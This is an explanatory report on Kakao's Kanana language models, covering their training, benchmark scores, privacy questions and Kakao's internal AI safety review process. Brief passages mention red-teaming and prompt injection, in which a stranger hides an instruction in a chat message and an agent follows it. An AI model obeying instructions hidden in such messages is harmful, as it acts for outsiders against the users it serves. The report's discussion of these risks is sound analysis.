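# Kakao and its Kanana models: a Korean AI developer's approach to safety

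## What is Kakao, and how did it come to build its own AI models?

Kakao is a South Korean internet company that runs the messaging app KakaoTalk and trains a family of AI models called Kanana, some of which anyone can download. South Korea has roughly 52 million people, and KakaoTalk had 49.677 million monthly users there in the third quarter of 2026, according to 정 (2026), in *카카오, 3분기 매출 2조867억·영업익 2403억원⋯카톡 광고·커머스 성장 [종합]*. The app also carries shopping, gifts and advertising, and other companies in the group run a bank, a taxi service and a music business.

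With that reach, a faulty answer or a leaked conversation could affect most households in the country. AI is also an expensive risk for Kakao. In the same quarter, the company made an operating profit of 240.3 billion won, while its AI services lost about 64 billion won.

### Language models in brief

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and generates text by choosing one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts so that the predicted tokens match real text more closely. A second round of training, on example answers and people's ratings, turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions.

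Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. A common estimate multiplies parameters by training tokens and then by six.

Some developers keep a model's parameters on their own servers and let users send in questions. Others publish the parameters, which makes the model open-weight, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. The developer cannot recall published parameters, and users don't have to keep any filter that came with them.

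### Kakao Brain, 2017 to 2024

Kakao's early consumer AI was a voice assistant, Kakao i, which it built into a smart speaker called Kakao Mini in 2017. That year it also founded Kakao Brain, a subsidiary for AI research.

Kakao Brain introduced its first large language model, KoGPT, in November 2021 as a Korean counterpart to OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Brain Unveils Korean Super Large AI Language Model 'KoGPT'* (2021) reported that it had 6 billion parameters and was trained on 200 billion tokens of Korean text. Kakao Brain's model card (the fact sheet that accompanies a downloadable model), *KakaoBrain project KoGPT*, gives the exact count as 6,166,502,400 parameters. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, training took about 7.4 × 10²¹ operations. Aju Business Daily noted at the time that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, which is about 28 times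 as many as KoGPT. KoGPT could judge whether a film review was favourable or summarise a short text, but it did not rival the largest American models.

KoGPT was open-weight, but its licence restricted how people could use it. The licence, CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, lets others copy the parameters if they give credit but forbids commercial use and the sharing of altered versions, so a university group that improved KoGPT could not publish the improved model. Most of the safety work that came with the download was a warning on the model card that the training data contained profanity and other harsh language, and that the model could produce socially unacceptable text. In October 2022 Kakao opened KoGPT to outside developers through a paid or metered API, which lets a program send text to Kakao's servers and get text back. Kakao's *[공지] 카카오브레인 KoGPT API 오픈 안내* (2022) listed summaries, question answering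 and sentence completion among its uses.

Kakao Brain was also developing image generators at the same time. It released a small one, minDALL-E, in December 2021 and a stronger one, Karlo, in 2022. Kakao later added an invisible watermark to Karlo's output. Such models learn from very large numbers of captioned images, so Kakao Brain built COYO-700M, a public dataset of about 747 million image-caption pairs. Its engineers started with about 10 billion image links and their descriptions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed tiny images, duplicates and images that automatic classifiers scored as pornographic. The dataset holds links and captions, not the image files. It was too large for anyone to check by hand, and Kakao Brain warned in its release notes that disturbing material might remain.

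Datasets of this kind have drawn two main objections. The first is that photographers, illustrators and the people in the photographs never agreed to the use. In 2023, artists and the picture agency Getty Images sued makers of image generators. The second is that screening can miss harmful images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a larger dataset from the same web archive, contained links to hundreds of verified images of child sexual abuse. His finding doesn't show that COYO contains such links, but the concern applies to COYO too because both projects relied on software to screen links that no person had checked.

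Kakao Brain presented Honeybee at the turn of 2024. It was a multimodal model that handled both images and text, so a user could ask it about a picture. Its new part was the connector between the image encoder and the language model. The connector represented the picture in fewer tokens while preserving the spatial relationships within it. The language model was Vicuna, a derivative of Meta's Llama, so Honeybee was a research advance built on another developer's model.

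By then the commercial side was falling behind schedule. In March 2023 Kakao Brain's managers promised a new large language model within months, along with upgrades to Karlo and a diagnostic service for hospitals, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Brain "Focusing on Image Generation AI Models and AI Healthcare"*. In May Kakao's then chief executive, Hong Eun-taek, postponed the language model to the second half of the year, KED Global's *Kakao to unveil upgraded Korean language chatbot KoGPT in H2* (2023) reported. Kakao next presented a family of language models in October 2024, and by then it had dropped the KoGPT name.

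### The reorganisation of 2024 and the Kanana name

Chung Shin-a became chief executive in March 2024, and within months Kakao moved Kakao Brain's model development into the parent company. Kakao said it wanted the people who trained models to work alongside the people who ran KakaoTalk. This was understandable, because after seven years Kakao Brain had a respectable list of research releases but no AI product that many Koreans used.

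The change came at a bad time for the company. In August 2024 prosecutors indicted its founder, Kim Beom-su, on a charge of manipulating the share price of SM Entertainment during a takeover battle. A court acquitted Kim in October 2025, an appeal court upheld the acquittal on 20 November 2026, and a week later prosecutors chose not to appeal further, which made the verdict final, as 최 (2026), in *'SM 시세조종' 김범수 무죄 확정…공소청 '상고 포기'[상보]* reported.

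Kakao announced Kanana at its developer conference in October 2024. Kanana was both a family of models and a new chat app in which AI companions would take part in private and group conversations. The next month, Chung told investors that a closed trial of the app would begin in early 2025 (The Korea Times, 2024). Kakao has since given the name to features inside KakaoTalk as well, so "Kanana" may refer to a model, the app or a KakaoTalk feature.

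Kakao trains its own models even though better ones are for sale. In 정 (2026), in *[일문일답] 카카오 "인적분할, 주주가치 제고 위한 결정⋯카카오X, 지주사 전환 계획 無"*, Chung said that most foreign models serve business customers, while Kakao needs cheap ones that can make sense of the context in its own data. The cost argument is plausible for an app with nearly 50 million users, where a small saving per answer adds up. The need for context matters for safety because that context is largely people's conversations.

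A second reorganisation is pending. In August 2026 Kakao's board voted to split the company in two, according to 정 (2026), in *카카오, 카카오AI와 카카오X로 인적 분할⋯김범수 "AI 시대 성장 구조 재설계" [상보]*. A new company called Kakao AI, under Chung, would take KakaoTalk and the models. The existing company, renamed Kakao X, would keep the stakes in the bank, the taxi service and the entertainment businesses. Shareholders vote on 17 December 2026. The plan needs support from two thirds of the votes present and a third of all shares, and small shareholders own 64.83% of the company, according to 정 (2026), in *[일문일답] 인적분할 주총 2개월 앞으로⋯소액주주 설득 나선 카카오 "자회사 매각 無"*. If shareholders approve the plan, the split takes effect on 1 January 2027.

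### Naver and the state's AI projects

Kakao's main domestic rival is Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search portal. Naver announced its language model HyperCLOVA in May 2021, half a year before Kakao's KoGPT. HyperCLOVA had 204 billion parameters, about 33 times as many as KoGPT. Naver also published a safety framework four months before Kakao did.

In 2025 the South Korean government set out to fund "sovereign" foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models that Korean teams build themselves and that could compete with American and Chinese ones. Kakao applied, but the science ministry rejected it and chose five other teams, from Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, an offshoot of a games company. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026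 and later admitted another start-up, Motif Technologies. In August it cut Motif as well because Motif scored lower on usability, although its model ranked tenth in the world on one widely used index. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage remain, and the ministry will pick the final two in early 2027, according to *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (박, 2026).

Because it lost, Kakao missed out on subsidised chips, and Kanana has not had the scrutiny that the ministry gave the competing models. The ministry assessed those models through benchmarks, expert review and user trials, and it praised LG's for reliability and risk management.

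Kakao did get into the state's next scheme, "AI for Everyone", which is to give every resident a free AI service based mainly on Korean models. 서 (2026), in *이통3사·카카오 '모두의 AI' 출사표⋯네이버는 불참*, reported that qualifying Korean models must make up at least half of the models in each service and foreign models at most a fifth, and that Naver Cloud chose not to apply. On 28 August 2026 the ministry selected consortia led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. Kakao's partners include several LG companies, Shinhan Bank and Seoul National University Hospital. 정 (2026), in *[모두의 AI③] 카카오 "톡하면 AI가 임무 완수하는 완결형 추구⋯10월 시범 서비스"* reported a plan to use two Kanana models and two of LG's EXAONE models, with a target of 5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

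The judges weighed each applicant's service quality and safety in the presentation round. But the ministry withheld scores and rankings at the applicants' request, according to 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*, so the public cannot tell how Kakao did. The state is lending the three consortia 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips, 256 to the top-ranked and 128 to each of the others. Because the rankings are not public, Kakao's share is also unknown.

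Kakao also supplies computing power to the state. In 2025 the ministry chose Kakao, Naver Cloud and NHN Cloud to buy and operate about 13,000 AI chips with public money, mostly for Korean companies and researchers to use.

### The partnership with OpenAI

In February 2025, Chung and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a partnership in Seoul. Kakao would use OpenAI's models alongside its own in its services, and the two companies would develop products together for Korean users. Kakao called this approach orchestration, which meant choosing whichever model suited each task, whether or not Kakao had built it.

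The main result so far is ChatGPT for Kakao, which opened inside KakaoTalk in October 2025 (주, 2026, *샘 올트먼, 카카오 판교 아지트서 정신아 대표 만난다*). It lets people use ChatGPT without leaving the messenger. Kakao says an add-on called Kakao Tools also lets it draw on Kakao's map, gift shop and music service. Since June 2026, people have been able to call ChatGPT into a one-to-one or group chat by typing "@", and ask it a question or request a picture (백, 2026, *카카오, 카톡 채팅방서 바로 묻고 답하는 ‘챗GPT 챗봇’ 출시*).

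ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's systems, so whatever a user types or uploads to it goes to OpenAI. OpenAI's general consumer terms allow it to train on these conversations unless the user opts out. Ordinary KakaoTalk messages do not need to leave Kakao for ChatGPT to work, but someone who asks it to settle an argument in a group chat may well paste in a friend's messages without the friend's consent.

Kanana in KakaoTalk, Kakao's own feature, instead processes the conversation and offers information before anyone asks, as 유 (2026) explained in *카카오톡 AI가 먼저 말을 건다···챗GPT와 다른 길 가는 '카나나'*. Kakao thus leaves general questions to a partner and uses its own models for work that requires access to private chats.

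The partnership was still growing in late 2026. 정 (2026), in *카카오, '카카오툴즈' 외연 넓힌다···에이전틱 AI 생태계 확장*, reported that in September Kakao connected seven more outside services to Kakao Tools, including the retailer Daiso's online shop and Shinhan Card. According to Lee (2026), in *‘ChatGPT for Kakao’ Reaches 13 Million Users*, sign-ups had passed 13 million by August, and users sent an average of six messages a day. Both figures come from Kakao, and the number of sign-ups overstates active use. In November the company forecast 10 million monthly users by the end of the year for all its AI services together, which would leave at least 3 million of those accounts idle in a given month. As 정 (2026), in *[컨콜 종합] 카카오 "더 속도감 있게 AI 서비스 확대* reported, Chung conceded on the November earnings call that AI services had spread more slowly than investors expected, and promised to put all of Kakao's resources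 into launching better ones quickly. The next service, a voice assistant called Kanana Space that can change settings, send gifts and transfer money on a user's behalf, goes to a limited group of testers in December 2026.

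## How are the Kanana models made, and what can they do?

Kakao built the first Kanana models to be cheap to train and strong in Korean. *Kanana* (Bak, Jung, Kim and colleagues, February 2025) describes the method for three sizes: Nano (2.1 billion parameters), Essence (9.8 billion) and Flag (32.5 billion). Kakao published only Nano's parameters, so nobody outside the company can repeat the tests on the other two.

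### Filtering the text

The training text consisted of 3 trillion tokens from English and Korean web pages, academic papers, encyclopaedia articles, program code, and example instructions with answers. The engineers kept only code whose licence permits free reuse. They found that public collections of papers and Wikipedia articles had missing passages and jumbled paragraphs, so they extracted much of that text again.

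Web pages went through two rounds of filtering. Software first removed duplicates, masked personal information and threw out pages that failed simple rules. A classifier, a small program trained to sort text, then picked out the better pages. A public classifier existed for English but not for Korean, so the team trained a Korean one to recognise educational writing. The standard method labelled most Korean pages uneducational, which left too few educational examples to learn from. So the team retrained the classifier several times, each time adding the educational pages the previous version had found.

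To test the filter, Kakao trained Meta's Llama 3 8B further on 25 billion tokens, half English and half Korean. With the same high-quality English text in both runs, filtering the Korean half raised the score on HAE-RAE, a test of Korean language and culture, from 72.59 to 75.99. The score on KMMLU, a set of Korean exam questions, rose from 41.96 to 44.19. Better English text also raised the Korean scores in all three comparisons, by between half a point and 1.3 points.

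This kind of filter selects for quality, not safety, so a clear, well-written page about poisons may well pass as educational.

### Two stages of training, then more layers

Kakao trained two models from scratch, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 26.8 billion. It trained each on 2.7 trillion tokens of mixed quality and then on 300 billion tokens from the best material. The engineers chose the data mixture for the second stage through short trials on the 8B model and reused it for the larger one.

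The second stage raised the 8B model's average over six tests from 46.81 to 57.44, and the 26.8B model's from 58.32 to 67.01. Most of the gain was in code and mathematics. The 8B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, went from 35.03 to 57.09, while its score on MMLU, a broad English knowledge test, rose by less than a point. The second stage worked, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from better text, because the figures don't include a model trained on another 300 billion ordinary tokens instead.

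Kakao next used depth up-scaling, a technique that Upstage introduced. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the one below. In depth up-scaling, engineers add layers to a trained model and then continue training it. Kakao turned the 26.8B model into Flag and the 8B model into Essence this way, training each on another 200 billion tokens. Flag averaged 69.15, about two points above the 26.8B model. Neither Flag nor Essence improved on HumanEval, a coding test.

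### How much computing this took

The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives the training compute of Flag in two parts:

- 26.8 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens: 6 × 26.8 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations
- 32.5 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens: 6 × 32.5 × 10⁹ × 0.2 × 10¹² ≈ 0.4 × 10²³ operations

The total is about 5.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly 70 times the compute of KoGPT. This is about 0.5% of the 10²⁶ threshold at which South Korea's AI Basic Act adds safety duties for large models.

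Bak and colleagues correctly wrote that Flag took less compute to train than Llama 3.1 8B, a model a quarter of its size. Meta reports about 15 trillion training tokens for Llama 3.1, so training its 8B model took roughly 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

Kakao claimed in its public notice on the research that it had cut training costs by more than half compared with models of similar size. Depth up-scaling accounts for little of this. The team put that saving at 11.06%, and the formula gives the same figure if the alternative was to train Flag and Essence at full size on 3 trillion tokens. The larger saving came from training on less text. Alibaba reports using up to 18 trillion tokens for its Qwen2.5 models, and if Qwen2.5 32B was trained on all 18 trillion, it took nearly seven times as much compute as Flag.

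### Shrinking a model

Kakao made Nano by shrinking the 8B model. The engineers ran a small sample of text through the 8B model and measured which of its internal parts responded most strongly. They then removed the least important parts (pruning), reducing the model first to 4.5 billion parameters and then to 2.1 billion. After each cut, they trained the smaller model to reproduce the 8B model's predictions, a process called distillation. These predictions contain more information than the text alone because they assign a probability to every possible next token.

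The team also trained a model of the same 2.1B design from scratch. It averaged 43.13 after 3 trillion tokens, while the distilled model averaged 50.06 after 0.3 trillion. This is the most persuasive experiment in the report, since the two models had the same design and the better one trained on a tenth as many tokens. However, the comparison favors distillation, because the distilled model trained only on the high-quality text and the compute count leaves out the training of the 8B model, which took about 1.4 × 10²³ operations. Kakao needed the 8B model for Essence anyway, so Nano required little extra compute.

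The method works only down to a certain size. The engineers shrank the model to as few as 192 million parameters, and at that size it scored 26.11 on MMLU, close to the 25 or so expected from guessing.

### From text predictor to assistant

Kakao then trained the models on 1.2 million examples of requests and answers. Code made up 492,000 of them and mathematics 260,000. Another 96,000, or 8%, concerned safety, with prompts about ethics, privacy, toxicity and bias.

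The team then used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The first round used a fixed collection of pairs. In the second, the model wrote new answers, and a separate reward model, trained on preference data, scored them. The team also removed the instruction-following, code and maths examples in turn to see what each contributed. Without the maths examples, maths scores fell by about 40% while other abilities held steady. The team reported no such test for the safety examples.

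### How good the 2025 models were

Kakao's own engineers ran the tests below on all three models, before any assistant training.

| Test | Kanana Flag 32.5B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English knowledge (MMLU) | 77.68 | 83.10 | 78.93 |
| Korean exams (KMMLU) | 62.10 | 63.15 | 53.00 |
| Korean language and culture (HAE-RAE) | 90.47 | 75.16 | 76.35 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 51.22 | 50.00 | 57.32 |
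| Coding (MBPP) | 63.40 | 73.40 | 66.60 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 70.05 | 82.41 | 81.73 |
| Average | 69.15 | 71.20 | 68.99 |

Flag was well ahead on HAE-RAE but 2 points behind Qwen2.5 on average. Without HAE-RAE, that gap grows to 5.5 points. By Bak and colleagues' own figures, Flag outperformed Llama 3.1 70B on KMMLU but not on MMLU, although they wrote that it did so on both.

The assistant version of Flag did better than Qwen2.5 in Korean, scoring 64.19 on KMMLU against Qwen2.5's 59.37. But on MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 57.82 against Qwen2.5's 81.90, and the team named mathematics as a weakness.

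### Kanana 1.5 and Kanana-2

Those scores are nearly two years old, and Kakao has replaced the models. In May 2025 it released four Kanana 1.5 models in two sizes, 2.1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Kakao said they were better at coding, mathematics and function calling. They could take in 32,000 tokens at once.

Two more models followed in July, according to Kakao (2025). One, Kanana-1.5-v-3b, could read images. The other, with 15.7 billion parameters, was Kakao's first mixture-of-experts model. In this design, layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a selector sends each token to a few of them. Kakao made the experts by copying parts of an existing 3B model and training further. The new model used about 3 billion parameters per token. Kakao reported that it matched the 8B model's ability closely with 37% of the computation per token.

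Kanana-2 extended the design in December 2025. Kakao's model card, *kanana-2-30b-a3b-thinking*, lists 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion in use at a time. The selector picks 6 of 128 experts for each token, and two shared experts always run. Kanana-2 works in six languages, up from two. Kakao (2025) released it in three versions: a base model, an assistant and a "thinking" model that reasons at length before it answers.

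Kakao aimed Kanana-2 at tool calling, in which a model writes a structured request, such as a calendar search for a given date, and other software carries it out. On the multi-turn part of a common test of this skill, the assistant scored 35.38, up from 11.38 for the 32.5B version of Kanana 1.5, but it still failed nearly two thirds of the tasks. AI agents depend on tool calling, and their mistakes can have consequences that a wrong answer in a chat would not.

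When Kakao announced Kanana-2, it said the model was on par with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. This was broadly fair for the original Qwen3 model, but Alibaba had released an update in July 2025, five months before the announcement. The updated thinking version beat Kanana's by 82.3 to 72.7 on a 2025 mathematics competition and by 53.6 to 34.3 on multi-turn tool use. Kanana's assistant version kept a wide lead on HAE-RAE, at 75.57 to 53.41. All these scores come from Kakao.

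A month later Kakao (2026) released four improved versions. It had added a reasoning training stage between the main training and the assistant training, and mixed in earlier material to keep the model from forgetting its Korean. The company said the new assistant beat Alibaba's updated one at following instructions, multi-turn tool use and Korean, though it gave no scores in the announcement.

### The small models and Kanana-o

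In July 2026, Kakao (2026) released a 3B model and a 1.3B model but kept a 0.9B model private. It trained the 3B model from scratch, then shrank it in steps by pruning and distillation, as it had done with Nano. In the 1.3B model, three of every four layers attend to only the last 1,024 tokens. This cuts the memory needed for a long conversation by up to 72.7%, which matters on a phone.

The assistant version of the 1.3B model answered 17.81% of short factual questions about Korea correctly, compared with 3.21% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B. Kakao's model scored 5.50 on multi-turn tool use. On IHEval, which tests whether a model follows the right instruction when several conflict, it scored 27.06, compared with 38.52 for Qwen3.5-2B. A low IHEval score is a concern for an agent that reads messages from strangers, because those messages can contain instructions.

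Kakao already relies on small models in its products. *카카오, '카나나' 경량 언어모델 4종 오픈소스 공개…스마트폰서 구동 가능* (박, 2026) lists uses including Kanana in KakaoTalk, chat and call summaries, and an AI assistant for public services.

Kanana-o handles text, images and speech together. In August 2026 Kakao reported that the model could read a text aloud in a requested mood or regional dialect. According to 정, it scored 94.5 on a Korean test of such instructions, between an OpenAI speech model at 91.10 and a Google one at 95.38. 변 (2026) reported in *카카오, 온디바이스용 '카나나-o' 모델 확보…멀티모달 AI 기술 순차 공개* that by October Kakao had a version that runs on a phone. Kakao plans to publish the part that processes sound by the end of the year.

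### The 155B model and where Kanana stands

Kakao's largest model has 155 billion parameters, of which it uses 17 billion per token. Noh Byung-seok, who leads model development, said in an interview published on 6 September 2026 that its training was nearly finished (Kim, 2026, *Kakao Bets Big on 155 Billion ‘Kanana’ Units*). It is smaller than the models that Korean rivals entered in the state's foundation-model contest. LG's has 750 billion parameters, SK Telecom's 688 billion and Upstage's 250 billion.

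In January Kakao compared the unfinished model with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. It reported similar scores on major tests after training on about 40% as much data. Zhipu has reported some 23 trillion tokens for its GLM-4.5 models. If Kakao's percentage refers to that figure, its model had been trained on about 9 trillion tokens. That would have taken roughly 9 × 10²³ operations, counting only the parameters in use, which is less than twice the compute of Flag. Later training would add to the total, but even counting all 155 billion parameters gives under 10²⁵ operations.

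Kanana is a capable mid-sized model family with an advantage in Korean, but it falls well short of the world's best models. Noh told Kim that the gap in capital made it impossible to think of competing with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Kakao planned to finish Kanana 2.6 around October and to change the design for Kanana 3. It also keeps trying to cut training costs. 심 (2026), in *카카오, LLM 학습비용 낮춘다…'1% 비용'으로 최적 학습률 예측*, reported on a method for predicting, at 1% of the cost, the best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

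### Which models the public can download

| Model | Date | Parameters | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, Essence, Flag | February 2025 | 2.1B, 9.8B, 32.5B | Nano only |
| Kanana 1.5 | May 2025 | 2.1B, 8B | Yes |
| Kanana 1.5, image and mixture-of-experts models | July 2025 | 3B, 15.7B | Yes |
| Kanana-2 | December 2025, January 2026 | 30B | Yes |
| Kanana-2 small models | July 2026 | 0.9B, 1.3B, 3B | 1.3B and 3B |
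| Kanana-2-155b-a17b | Nearly trained in September 2026 | 155B | Internal in September |

Kakao has also published two kinds of specialised model. In October 2026 it released two models for searching text by meaning (박, 2026, *카카오, '카나나' 임베딩 모델 공개…개인화 AI 에이전트 개발 활용 가능*). In November it released a model that helps agents make choices from text and images, such as how to sort a customer's request (Seoul Shinmun, 2026, *카카오, AI 판단 돕는 의사결정 모델 오픈소스 공개*).

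Kakao has changed the licences it uses for its models. It released Nano for non-commercial use only. It released the four models of May 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone modify, sell and redistribute the work. Kanana-2 and the small models are under Kakao's own licence, which allows commercial use on certain conditions.

Kakao publishes base models as well as assistants. The base models have not gone through assistant training, which includes the safety examples. Whoever downloads a base model decides whether to train it on safety examples.

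### Why Kakao uses several sizes

Kakao sends each request to a model that suits its difficulty. Small models write simple replies, while larger ones handle harder requests, such as Noh's example of planning a trip to Jeju Island. The computation for each token grows with the number of parameters the model uses for it, so the 155B model needs about 13 times as much as the 1.3B model. When the model runs on the user's phone, Kakao pays almost nothing for the answer.

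Language adds to the cost too. Noh said that Alibaba's Qwen models need 1.6 times as many tokens as Kanana for the same Korean text. He also argued against depending on outside models, since a supplier could double its prices overnight. Chung has described a target of cutting the cost of running models by up to 90%.

At its October 2026 conference, Kakao said its aim was the "closest" AI, not the biggest, according to 이 (2026), in *쉬운 일은 폰에서" 카카오 AI, GPU 덜 쓰는 '카나나' 전략*. The weak point is deciding which questions a small model can handle. A question can look simple but require knowledge that a small model lacks, and the user may get a fluent wrong answer with no sign that a better model was available.

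### Does Kakao train on KakaoTalk conversations?

Bak and colleagues wrote that all their data came from public sources and none from Kakao's products or services. Kakao makes a similar statement on its model cards for the 15.7B model of 2025, Kanana-2 and the small models of July 2026.

On the newer cards, Kakao makes a narrower claim, saying that it used no "Kakao user data" in either main or assistant training. It no longer says that all the data was public or that none came from its services, so the statement would allow for articles or other material that Kakao owns. The published parameters don't show which texts the models were trained on, so an outsider would need Kakao's records to confirm any of this.

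Kakao gave no such assurance about the 155B model in its January announcement, and Noh gave none in the September interview. This isn't evidence that Kakao used private messages, but the question matters most for this model because Noh described conversations with family and friends as the data that sets Kakao apart from its foreign rivals.

In 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, fined the start-up Scatter Lab 103.3 million won over its chatbot Iruda. Scatter Lab had developed Iruda using KakaoTalk conversations that about 600,000 people had uploaded to its relationship-advice apps. Its privacy policy mentioned developing new services, and the company treated logging in as agreement. The commission ruled that this was not valid consent. By that reasoning, a general clause in KakaoTalk's terms about improving services would be a weak basis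 for training Kanana on chats.

In January 2025 the commission fined Kakao Pay, the Kakao group's payments affiliate, about 6 billion won for sending some 40 million users' data without their consent to the Chinese payment company Alipay. Alipay had used the data to build a model that scored customers, and the commission ordered it to destroy the model.

Kakao wants its models to read conversations while they work, which is separate from training on them. Noh describes a model on the phone that detects that two people plan to meet at Gangnam Station and suggests a place. What it learns about the user stays on the device, and only difficult questions go to Kakao's servers, with personal information removed. 정 (2026) reported in *15년간 세상 연결한 카톡, AI로 확장"⋯카카오, 신규 AI 서비스·대거 공개* that Kakao also promised at the October conference to keep its agents within what each user has agreed to.

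Processing messages on the phone protects privacy, because a message that never leaves the device cannot leak from a server. Harder questions are less safe because they are sent to a server. Software can remove names and phone numbers, but an account of a family quarrel or an illness may still identify the people in it, and harder questions are the most likely to need that context. The other person in the chat may not have agreed to their messages being processed.

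## What does Kakao's safety framework require, and who enforces it?

Kakao requires an internal safety review before it releases an AI model or service. Its chief executive makes the final decision, and nobody outside the company has to approve a release. Kakao began writing its rules in 2018, first as general promises and later as procedures.

### From a charter to a checklist

In January 2018 Kakao published an Algorithm Ethics Charter, the first from a South Korean company. In *AI Ethics*, Kakao promises that nobody inside or outside the company will manipulate its algorithms. It also promises to explain them to users, but only as far as Kakao itself judges that this doesn't harm its competitiveness. Kakao added clauses on inclusion in 2019, children in 2020 and privacy in 2022.

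In March 2023, Kakao and its main affiliates rewrote the charter as guidelines for responsible AI, with nine principles including human rights, non-discrimination, security and transparency. The transparency principle kept the exception for competitiveness.

Kakao added a tenth principle in late 2024, committing to try to prevent people from depending on AI so heavily that they lose their autonomy or come to physical, mental or social harm. In its yearly report on technology ethics, *2024 카카오 그룹 기술윤리 보고서* (2024), Kakao explained that flawed technology and users' over-reliance had together put lives at risk. The Korean Society of AI Ethics advised on the wording, and Kakao presented the principle at a UN forum in Geneva that November (Kakao, 2024). The principle is sensible for a company that offers AI companions in a chat app, but Kakao set no measure of dependence, such as hours of use,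 so it is hard to tell when a service violates it.

Kakao also wanted a way to check whether its teams followed the principles. In November 2023 it finished a self-assessment with 63 questions, and in June 2024 the group agreed on a "Checklist for Safe AI" based on its seven most basic topics. The checklist covers four stages of development:

- planning and design
- collecting and processing data
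- building the model or service
- operation and monitoring

The technology or AI lead at each affiliate fills in the checklist before a launch or update. Lawyers review it, the affiliate's chief executive signs it, and the affiliate sends it to the group's technology ethics subcommittee, which keeps it on file. Ten companies take part, including the bank and the taxi service. The signature makes the chief executive responsible, which is useful if something goes wrong, but the chief executive also answers for the affiliate's revenue. Kakao calls the subcommittee a "control tower" but doesn't describe any power to reject a signed checklist.

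In 2025 the subcommittee added a checklist for protecting children and teenagers, which draws on a UNICEF method for assessing digital products (Digital Today, 2025).

### How Kakao ASI works

Kakao announced the Kakao AI Safety Initiative, or Kakao ASI, in October 2024. It consists of the ten principles, a cycle for managing risks, and a chain of people who approve the results.

The cycle consists of identifying, assessing and responding to risks. Kakao says it repeats this from a system's design to updates after release. It sorts risks by whether the AI or people cause them. Risks from the AI include wrong or incomplete answers and "model autonomy", meaning that a system behaves unpredictably as it becomes more advanced. Risks from people include deliberate misuse and negligence.

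This distinction helps in choosing a remedy. A model that invents facts may need more training, while stopping a fraudster who uses a sound model calls for a filter or a ban. But some failures have both causes, such as when a malicious stranger hides an instruction in a message and an AI agent follows it because its model is too easy to manipulate.

The AI Safety team rates each risk as low, moderate or high, according to Kakao (2025). The team uses standard tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. If a risk is high, Kakao retrains the model or adds controls, then assesses it again. It releases the model only once the rating is moderate or lower.

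Suppose a Kakao team wants to launch an assistant that reads a group chat and books a restaurant. Under the procedure in Kakao's 2025 report, the team would go through these steps:

1. The team works through a self-check on minimum requirements such as security and privacy, and then asks AI Safety for a review.
2. AI Safety meets the team to learn how the service works and consults the privacy, legal, security, external affairs and public relations departments. They might ask whether everyone in the chat has agreed to let the assistant read it, and who pays for a mistaken booking.
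3. AI Safety sends back its opinion and test results. The team changes the service, and they repeat the exchange if necessary.
4. The team submits the Checklist for Safe AI, and the case goes to the Enterprise Risk Management Committee, which reports directly to the chief executive.
5. Top management gives the final approval.

Tools that only staff use can skip the last two steps, but their developers must still make the changes that AI Safety considers necessary. For a new model, AI Safety shares its assessment with the risk committee for review, and the chief executive approves the release.

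### Where the safety team sits

Everyone in this chain works for the chief executive, so the process depends on her willingness to delay a product. The safety team, AI Safety, was even closer to the people it checked in 2024. Kakao set it up that April inside Kanana X, the division in charge of its AI services. Lee Sang-ho, who led Kanana X, also chaired the group's technology ethics subcommittee, so one executive was responsible for both the AI products and the ethics rules that applied to them.

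Putting safety staff in a product division can make sense because they hear about plans early, when changes are easy to make. But they also need to be able to take objections to someone above the executive whose product they are reviewing. The risk committee could fill that role if AI Safety can go to it directly.

It isn't clear which division the team belongs to now. Kakao's 2025 report calls it a "dedicated department" and shows it below the risk committee, but doesn't name the division. In July 2026, Kim Kyung-hoon still led the team, as he had in 2024, and Kim Se-woong chaired the subcommittee (Lee, 2026, *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics*).

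The company's planned split could change the arrangement again. AI Safety would presumably go to Kakao AI, and the group would have to decide whether one subcommittee should still collect checklists from the affiliates under Kakao X.

### What the published rules leave out

Kakao has published no capability thresholds for Kakao ASI, such as a score on a test of hacking skill above which the company would hold a model back. It also has not publicly defined "moderate" and "high", so an outsider who saw a model's test results couldn't tell whether AI Safety had rated the model correctly.

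The rule about high risks is a condition for release, but Kakao doesn't state what would make it stop training a model or shut down a running service. This gap matters more for an open-weight model, which Kakao can't recall, than for a chatbot on its own servers, which it can switch off. Kakao therefore has to find any problems with an open-weight model in the assessment before release.

Kakao ASI also doesn't require an outside audit. The assurance firm BSI Korea verified most of the data in Kakao's 2025 report, but this was a check on corporate reporting, not an independent test of the models.

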